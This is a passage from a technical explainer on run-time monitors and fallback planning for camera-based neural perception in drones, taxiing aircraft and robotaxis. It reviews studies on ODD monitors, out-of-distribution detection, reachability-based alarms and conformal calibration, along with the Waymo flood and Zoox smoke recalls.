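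The algorithm sorted these conditions into ten groups. Each group has a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street, and a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something in similar conditions. The monitor is called fuzzy because an image can belong partly to a group. Two of the ten groups predicted misses. One covered certain very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other covered images of city streets on overcast days with a particular mix of brightness, contrast and clearness. The team excluded both and wrote the other eight as an ODD in the format of ISO 34503, a standard for readable ODD descriptions. About 87% of the images kept for validation fell inside it.

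An engineer can read such a description and argue with it, which is hardly possible with a neural network's activations. But the monitor worked badly as an alarm. The detector still missed something in about 41% of the images inside the ODD, and the monitor flagged only about 4% of these. It flagged none of the images with a hazardous miss (a missed stopped car directly ahead), though there were only about 11 of them.

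The monitor had the advantage of seldom interfering. In the test on hazardous misses, it needlessly rejected about 3% of images. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but needlessly rejected 77% of images. Salvi and colleagues say their monitor's benefit was small because the ODD had already removed the worst conditions, but two images in five still contained a miss, which makes that explanation hard to accept.

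The paper's safety calculation also shows that a group the algorithm labels as reliable can still be far from good enough. For the eight groups that were kept, the calculation uses a miss rate of 23% per frame, which includes an allowance for sampling error. It assumes that a car travelling at 40 km/h meets a stopped car every 500 metres, and that every miss leads to a crash. The result is 5.1 hazardous misses in 10,000 frames, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second. This is deliberately pessimistic, since one missed frame rarely causes a crash, and the paper leaves a human expert to decide whether the figure is acceptable. Developers have to choose the acceptable miss rate first and then see which conditions meet it.

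The paper also assumes a separate monitor that notices when the car leaves the ODD, and does not build one.

### Errors on familiar images and harmless unfamiliar ones

A condition monitor can also check how unusual an image looks compared with the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Developers like this method because they do not have to list every kind of bad weather or camera fault in advance.

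Dario and colleagues built a simple version for the runway detector. It measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are). If any of the four values lies at the extreme end of its range in the training images, the monitor rejects the image. They compared it with the monitor that checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and with a correctness monitor that uses the network's internal activity.

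The detector was wrong on 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. These errors include inaccurate boxes as well as missed runways, since the team required an intersection over union of at least 0.7. The detector was wrong on 22% of the images that the position monitor rejected and about 22% of those that the unusual-image monitor rejected, so these images were hardly more likely to contain an error than the test images overall. The correctness monitor did better, as the detector was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected.

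Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the images that the detector handled correctly. The detector was wrong on 18% of the images that all three accepted.

These figures support two objections that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues raised in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), which Dario and colleagues summarise. A model can fail on images that closely resemble its training data, and it can succeed on images that do not. How unfamiliar an image looks is therefore at best a rough guide to whether the model will fail on it. Guérin and colleagues prefer to judge a monitor by whether it rejects the inputs on which that particular model fails, which they call inputs outside the model's scope.

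The runway team then altered the test images to imitate bad weather and camera faults. The table shows how the unusual-image monitor responded.

| Images | Detector wrong | Share of wrong images rejected | Share of correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |

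In every row, the monitor rejected images the detector got wrong and images it got right at similar rates. It can detect some conditions, but not the individual errors within them. This is good enough in heavy noise, where the detector is nearly useless and the machine should not rely on it. In heavy fog, the monitor rejected almost every image, although the detector was right on 71% of them. Frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the monitor was slightly less likely to reject a wrong result than it was on ordinary images.

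Condition monitors can miss errors on familiar images, but they were never meant to catch every error. The failure rates in the day and night example include errors on ordinary images, and the permitted speed has to allow for them. If the rate is still too high, the machine needs a better detector or an independent check such as lidar, because monitoring the weather will not lower the rate.

Dario and colleagues reply that a high rejection rate for harmless unfamiliar images is acceptable when the conditions that produce them are rare. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the machine does after rejecting an image. Rejecting a few foggy images does little harm if the aircraft can land with other instruments, but a delivery service that has to stop for a foggy week may find the rejections unacceptable. Developers can also test the detector in fog and extend the ODD if it does well. However,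 Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like theirs still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

### Errors that matter and errors that do not

A behaviour monitor is designed to detect harm directly, whereas a monitor judged by the model's errors is also judged on many errors that do no harm. In Salvi and colleagues' test, 41% of the images contained a miss, but only about 0.5% contained a hazardous one.

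*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) tests the idea on a simulated light aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres a second. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller steers using these estimates. The aircraft fails if it leaves the runway, which at one of the airports means moving 10 metres from the centreline.

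They made their training data as follows:

1. They produced a simulated camera image for each point on a fine grid of positions and headings, and recorded how the controller would steer there.
2. From these commands and the aircraft's equations of motion, they calculated every starting state from which it would leave the runway within eight seconds.
3. They labelled an image "unsafe" if the aircraft's state belonged to this set, and "safe" otherwise.
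4. They trained an image classifier on 240,000 of these images, from three runways in the morning and at night.

These labels often differed from the more obvious kind, which mark an image as unsafe whenever the network's estimate is wrong by more than a threshold. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states where the estimate was poor, because the controller corrected the course, but ended up on the grass from others where the error was small. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem.

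The same error in the estimate can be trivial or disastrous, depending on where the aircraft is. An aircraft that points 20 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways at about 1.7 metres a second. If it starts on the centreline, it takes almost six seconds to reach the edge, and later images may correct the mistake in that time. If it starts 8 metres out, it reaches the edge in little more than one second.

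Training five copies of the network and flagging images on which they disagreed did not work well either. The copies agreed on a wrong estimate in some dangerous states and disagreed in some harmless ones.

The follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), covers more conditions and shows how hard such failures are to guess. In the morning, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off. At night, the marking was too dark to recognise, and the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point. An ODD that permitted clear mornings and excluded nights would have allowed the run that failed and ruled out the one that succeeded.

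The team tested the new classifier in the evening, a time of day missing from its training data, and included two new runways. It caught 98% of the unsafe images and classified 94% of all images correctly. With a stricter threshold, it caught 99.2% of the unsafe images, but its overall accuracy fell to about 90%. On one of the new runways, the stricter classifier was right only about 71% of the time, mostly because it flagged safe images. It also did poorly with yellow runway lines, which none of its training runways had. Slowing the aircraft after an alarm reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%, compared with 18.24% for the earlier classifier.

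The experiments are good evidence that prediction error is the wrong label for training an alarm, but weaker evidence that the method would work on a street. Three numbers describe the state of the taxiing aircraft, and nothing else on the runway moves. On a street, no known equation predicts how pedestrians will move, so nobody can calculate the full set of states that lead to a collision. The classifier also uses the same camera image as the network it monitors, so glare could affect both.

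For cars, *EvoEye* (2026) takes a similar approach without calculating the whole set. Its monitor reads signals from inside the driving software and gives a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within a given time. A monitor trained on a fixed collection of drives may be unreliable for rare behaviour, so the method uses the current monitor to choose new scenarios to collect, then retrains it. However, the signals from the driving software may look normal when the detector has missed a pedestrian.

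A behaviour monitor with its own distance sensor, like the lidar monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations, avoids this problem. However, it also needs retesting after an update to the driving software.

### Floodwater: a correct detection and a wrong response

Waymo's recall after the San Antonio flood of 20 April 2026 shows why checking detections is not enough. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) confirms that the robotaxi had detected the water when it drove on. The flood then swept it into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

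A behaviour monitor could have caught the mistake with a simple rule, such as forbidding the car from entering water unless it has established that the water is passable. A correctness monitor would have flagged nothing, because the detection was right.

On the day of the flood, Waymo tightened its cars' operating conditions as a first remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. All the affected vehicles had these limits by the end of that day. Waymo decided on a recall four days later and was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. In its letter about the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to describe that remedy once it had one.

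The speed of this response shows an advantage of condition limits. Nobody had to retrain a detector or prove that it could judge the depth of moving water. The limits only required knowing where and when floods were likely, which is an easier problem. But they also reduced Waymo's service. Texas Public Radio describes the pause in San Antonio as the company's longest there, and notes that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater earlier the same month.

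Waymo's cars had trouble with floods again in November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams before the company suspended service in the city. The April limits were for faster roads, so they may not have applied to these streets. A storm can take a whole city outside the ODD within an hour, and a limit that only prevents new trips does little for cars already on the road.

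### Smoke: a condition that the car did not recognise

The third objection to condition monitors is that they can fail in the very conditions they are meant to detect. Fog can cause failures in a fog detector as well as in a pedestrian detector, as it did in the weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tested.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, ran into this problem with smoke. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), one of its empty vehicles came to a fire scene in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had yet closed it off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and firefighters or other responders placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

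Zoox recalled the software on all 105 vehicles because it might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. In the interim, the company strengthened its existing procedures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. On 15 July it released a software update to improve smoke detection. Zoox said it had found no other event of this kind.

Unlike the Waymo in San Antonio, the Zoox vehicle may not have recognised the hazard. Independent information also helps less with smoke than with heavy rain. A weather service can warn of heavy rain hours ahead, and the rain covers a wide area. A fire can start two streets away, and a robotaxi may reach it before any dispatcher has told the company. Keeping vehicles away from known fires is sensible, but it does not help in the first few minutes of a fire.

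A monitor could solve part of the problem by following the light curtain's rule and requiring positive evidence that conditions are good. For example, a car might have to confirm regularly that it can recognise lane markings or mapped buildings at the distance its speed requires. Smoke, fog, glare or a dirty lens would make this check fail, and the monitor would not need to identify the cause. However, faded paint or a parked lorry would sometimes slow the car unnecessarily. The check would also miss hazards in clear air, such as someone in dark clothing on a well-marked road.

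### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards increasingly call for developers to state operating conditions and monitor for departures from them. In aviation, the European regulator EASA defines an ODD for the learned component itself, as the conditions under which it is "specifically designed to function as intended". Dario and colleagues report that safety authorities recommend specifying an ODD first and then collecting training data to represent it, and that EASA and others stress the need to monitor for unfamiliar data. The first recommendation takes some care to follow, since only 64% of a public set of 12,212 runway images fell inside the team's own ODD.

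ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even though no part has broken, as is usual when a detector misses someone. Manufacturers following it identify the conditions that can trigger such hazards, reduce the risk, and keep looking for new ones once the vehicles are in use. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles and includes safety measures during operation. Both leave the choice of run-time monitor largely to the manufacturer. ISO 34503 is more specific about how to describe the ODD. According to Salvi and colleagues, its default format requires a monitor that detects when the vehicle leaves the stated conditions.

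These documents omit the most important number, how often a detector may miss a person in each condition. A manufacturer can write a careful ODD, monitor every limit in it, and still permit a speed that its test results do not support.

In the United States, NHTSA has so far dealt with the problem mainly after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 its head told developers of driverless cars to stop their vehicles interfering with emergency crews, citing a "clear pattern", according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that he gave them until the end of that month, and that the failures he listed included not recognising smoke and flares. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the agency also plans broader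 competency standards for automated vehicles, which it aims to complete before President Trump's current term ends.

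## Planning a fallback before it is needed

An alarm helps only if the machine can still do something safe when it sounds. Suppose a delivery drone navigates a city with a camera and a neural network, and a monitor raises the same alarm wherever the network fails. If the network fails over an empty field, the drone can land. If it fails over a busy road, landing puts the drone in traffic, and without the network the drone cannot look for a better place.

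Engineers can prevent this by changing how the drone flies while everything still works, so that it always has a safe landing place within reach. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method for this. The simple controller in a Simplex system needs a correct description of the situation when it takes over, whereas this fallback has to work after the network has stopped providing one.

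### What still works when the network fails

The method needs three things from its designers:

- **A perception error bound:** the largest error in the network's estimates that normal control has to tolerate. In the drone simulations, the estimated position may be up to 5 centimetres off in each direction. Any larger error counts as a perception fault.
- **A fallback measurement:** whatever the machine can still measure correctly after a fault. The drone's internal sensors give its tilt and speed, but not its position.
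- **A recovery set:** a group of states in which the machine stays safe under a rule that uses only the fallback measurement. A drone that has landed away from the road and switched off its motors is in a recovery set, because it needs no obstacle detector to stay out of trouble.

The light curtain's designers could establish a safe state once, in the factory, but the drone's computer has to check at every step whether the drone can still reach a recovery set.

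### The control loop

The drone uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans each time:

1. The network estimates the drone's position, and the monitor calculates an anomaly score that should rise when the estimate becomes unreliable.
2. If the score is below the alarm threshold, the computer plans a normal route to the goal and a fallback that ends in a recovery set. The fallback may use only the fallback measurement.
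3. The computer checks the fallback against every position error within the bound and every gust of wind up to a set strength. All the resulting paths must avoid forbidden areas and end in the recovery set.
4. The two plans must begin with the same action, which the drone carries out.
5. If the score crosses the threshold at the next step, the drone continues with the fallback it planned one step earlier.

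Both plans start with the same action, so the drone has already completed the first step of its fallback by the time the alarm sounds. It uses the older plan because the newest position estimate may be wrong.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone always has a fallback, provided that it starts with one and the alarm comes no later than the first fault. At every step, the computer can reuse the rest of the old fallback and then plan to stay in the recovery set, so it has a valid new fallback even if it finds nothing better.

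In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road 2 metres wide, and the ground on either side was a recovery set. Its computer planned 1.65 seconds ahead and at first kept a landing on the near side within reach. The drone then slowed down and crossed only when the computer had found a path that could end on the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the fault, the drone came down on the road. In another simulation, the vision system failed during a landing. The drone with a planned fallback climbed back into open air, while a drone whose controller did not allow for vision failure crashed.

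To stay safe in this way, the drone has to slow down before the road on every flight, even when the network works perfectly. The simulations were also simple. The drone moved in only two dimensions and had a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not whether a real monitor would detect a failure.

### Calibrating the alarm

A real monitor has only an imperfect anomaly score, which could come from any of the signals that correctness and operation monitors use. The engineers have to decide how high the score may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using recorded failures:

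1. The engineers record many separate runs in the expected conditions, with equipment that measures the machine's true position.
2. In each run with a perception fault, they note the anomaly score at the first moment when the error exceeds the bound.
3. They set the threshold low enough that only a small share of these scores fall below it.

Suppose they have 19 runs with a fault and set the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores. If the next fault arises in the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The chance that it is the lowest, and so fails to trigger the alarm, is 1 in 20, or 5%. This holds however the scores are distributed.

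The paper's general guarantee is somewhat looser:

chance of missing a fault ≤ δ + 1 ÷ (n + 1) + shift.

Here δ is the chosen tolerance, n is the number of calibration runs with a fault, and the last term measures how much conditions in use differ from those in calibration. In the example, δ is 5%, so the bound is 10% if conditions are the same.

The engineers use only one moment from each run because separate runs can be independent, whereas neighbouring frames are not. One moment is enough because the machine only has to start its fallback once.

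A poor anomaly score causes unneeded landings, but it does not weaken the safety guarantee. If the score were unrelated to the errors, the threshold would have to be so low that the alarm sounded almost all the time.

The guarantee requires at least 20 recorded faults for a useful alarm that misses at most 5% of faults, and at least 100,000 for one that misses at most one in 100,000. Fewer recorded faults are needed if faults are rare, because the alarm can then miss a larger share of them. If one trip in 1,000 has a fault and the alarm misses 5% of faults, only one trip in 20,000 has a fault without an alarm.

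The guarantee is also an average over all the conditions in the calibration runs. If fog caused 4% of the faults, a monitor could miss every fault in fog and still stay within a 5% limit on missed faults. The problem is worse in conditions the runs did not include. An alarm calibrated in rain and snow might not respond to smoke, and the shift term could then be large enough to make the guarantee worthless. Nobody can put a useful limit on this term without further assumptions about the new conditions.

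### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete method on an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, where it had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centreline. They trained its network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. Every run began in clear weather, but in about a third the view got worse after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise.

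The fallback was to brake to a standstill, which requires knowing only the aircraft's speed, and internal sensors measure that. The error bound was 1.3 metres for the distance from the centreline and 7 degrees for the heading. The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly.

The error bounds affect how far the aircraft can move from the centreline in normal operation. Suppose it needs three seconds to stop, during which it rolls 7.5 metres. If it is really pointing 7 degrees to one side, it drifts 0.9 metres towards the edge while braking. With another 1.3 metres for the position error, the aircraft has to stay within an estimated 3.8 metres of the centreline. Doubling both bounds would reduce this to 1.6 metres. Tighter bounds give the aircraft more room but cause more alarms, because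 smaller errors count as faults.

The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The share of faults it missed stayed within every guaranteed limit they tried. The fallback almost never started in a run without a fault, even when the limit was as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have left it if they had continued.

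The other stops, up to a fifth of them, were unnecessary. They do not count as false alarms in the paper because the estimate was outside the bound, but the error would have done no harm. The safety result is also somewhat uncertain because only about 300 of the 900 test runs had bad weather. Even with no failures in 300 runs, the true failure rate in bad weather could be as high as 1%.

The test is good evidence that a few trial runs can calibrate an alarm for known kinds of bad weather. But a fallback is easy to provide in this test because the aircraft moves slowly, nothing else is on the runway, and a stopped aircraft counts as safe in the simulation. A stopped aircraft would not be safe if another were about to land.

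A car could use the same loop to keep a stretch of hard shoulder within reach, but the loop would give much less protection to the pedestrian behind the parked van. The last good image does not show her, so the planned fallback may go through the place where she steps out. The proof does not cover her either, because it allows only for disturbances of limited size, such as wind. To include her, the planner would have to treat every hidden space as occupied, which would slow the car.

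### Finding landing places during the flight

In the 2023 method, engineers choose the recovery sets in advance, and the drone cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, even if the alarm turns out to be harmless. Later work by overlapping teams at Stanford addresses both problems.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe AESOP, a system that evaluates an alarm before choosing a response. A fast check compares the current scene with earlier ones 20 times a second. If the scene is unusual, a large language model assesses whether it is dangerous and, if so, selects a fallback. While the model runs, the drone moves only in ways that keep both its original route and its fallbacks open.

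The fast check was 357 times as fast as asking GPT-4 over a network, which implies a wait of about 18 seconds for GPT-4's answer. Newer models may respond sooner, but the planner still has to assume a maximum waiting time. If the answer takes longer than that, the drone may lose some of its fallback options. A drone can hover while it waits, but a car in traffic would have trouble keeping several fallbacks available for that long.

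*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that looks for places a drone could land before any alarm. During normal flight, a model that handles both images and text searches the camera image for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs". The search takes about 6 seconds, and the drone stores the coordinates of the places it finds. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list possible dangers, such as heat or people nearby. After an alarm, the drone only has to check for these dangers and plan a path, which takes about 1.3 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 18 metres.

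The stored places may no longer be safe when the drone needs them, for example because people have walked onto the roof. FORTRESS checks for this with an object detector, so the fault that triggered the alarm could also spoil the check. Even without such a fault, the check makes errors. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised 82% of the unsafe scenes and 98% of the safe ones. Versions using two other language models recognised only 51% and 59% of the unsafe scenes.

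FORTRESS also does not guarantee in advance that a fallback path exists. Fallback-Safe MPC confirms before each move that there is a path to a recovery set, whereas FORTRESS starts searching for a path after the alarm and tries another stored place if the first is unreachable.

### Correcting the estimate instead of switching

A machine can sometimes avoid the fallback by allowing for the network's errors and carrying on. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, do this for a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. Their method has three steps:

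1. Before the car is in use, they record what the detector reports in many kinds of weather, together with the true situation. A second network learns which true situations could lie behind each report.
2. On the road, this network turns each report into a set of possible situations. If the detector reports a car 20 metres ahead, for instance, the true distance might be anything from 14 to 22 metres.
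3. The controller acts as if the riskiest situation in the set were the true one, in this case a distance of 14 metres.

The correction is always active, so it needs no alarm or threshold. The team tested it in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real detectors and no correction, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and in these 33 the car took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

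Miao and colleagues found that in the 12 remaining failures, the true situation sometimes lay outside the predicted set. This also happened in about 9% of their test data. At ten frames a second, the correction would give no guarantee for almost one frame every second. Their results also suggest that safety depends heavily on the steering method. One of the three methods was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios, while another was safe in only six on the same roads and in the same weather.

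Correction works well when the detector reports the right object at the wrong distance, but much less well when it misses a pedestrian. Whenever the detector reported no objects, the set of possible situations would have to include a person just ahead of the car, so the car would brake on every empty road.

A machine can also combine correction with a fallback. The robot in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces a missing camera view with a predicted one and checks whether the prediction is still reliable. If any check fails, the robot stops using that prediction for the rest of the task and switches to a control method it learned for missing views. This helps when a camera goes dark, which is easy to notice, but not when the image is clear and the detector misses someone.

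### Slowing down, restricting routes and asking for help

A machine has several options between carrying on and stopping completely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends matching the response to the remaining physical margin and the possible harm. Slight uncertainty may only require a second look or a lower speed, while the loss of an essential sensor may require the fallback at once. Every alarm should have a stated response and a deadline for carrying it out.

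Slowing down is often a good first response because it makes a fallback easier to reach. With a delay of 0.7 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 11 metres from 30 km/h. The car can therefore slow down on a suspicious reading well before there is reason to brake hard, as long as the traffic behind has time to react.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes three categories of stop from a machinery standard: cutting power at once, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping under control while keeping power on. A legged robot needs power to stay upright, and it may fall if it freezes mid-step. The right order of responses therefore depends on the machine, and each response has to work without the part that has failed.

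Restricting routes keeps a machine away from places where it has no good fallback. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo stopped using interstates nationwide after California barred it from the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it did so because the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped when police officers signalled them to. The route restriction addresses the closed lanes, but police officers can direct traffic at any junction in a city, so the second problem needed a software change.

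A remote operator can help when the software cannot interpret a situation, such as a blocked street, if the car can wait safely for an answer. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot needs a safe way to wait whenever the handover could take longer than its remaining margin allows. The Waymo cars that stopped in junctions during San Francisco's power cut had no safe way to wait. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail.

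### When the way out is gone

Sometimes there is no recovery set nearby. A drone that has to cross a wide river may not have a landing place within reach all the way across. Fallback-Safe MPC would then keep it on the near bank, where it is safe but cannot deliver its parcel. A car in a long tunnel is in a worse position, because it may already be far from the nearest safe place to stop when conditions change.

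A fallback can also be too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated cases in which its system failed. The fallback had started in all 30, so a better alarm would have done little to help, and 24 ended in a safety failure. The paper concludes that its monitor generally detected the problem, but that the fallback controller could not always recover in dense traffic or where the required route left little room.

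A single fault can disable both the normal system and its fallback. Fallback-Safe MPC assumes that the fallback measurement is always correct, but a wheel sensor can report a speed of zero if the wheels lock while the aircraft is still sliding on an icy runway. Gao and colleagues note that a failure in the power supply, the memory or the scheduling of computing tasks can stop both the main software and its safeguards. Designers therefore have to check what the fallback depends on, including the power supply.

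Finally, the alarm may come too late. Suppose a wrong estimate turns the taxiing aircraft 20 degrees off course when it is 3 metres from the edge of the runway. If it brakes at once, it stops in three seconds, having drifted 2.6 metres sideways, and stays on the runway. If the alarm comes half a second later, it drifts another 0.9 metres before braking and ends up on the grass.
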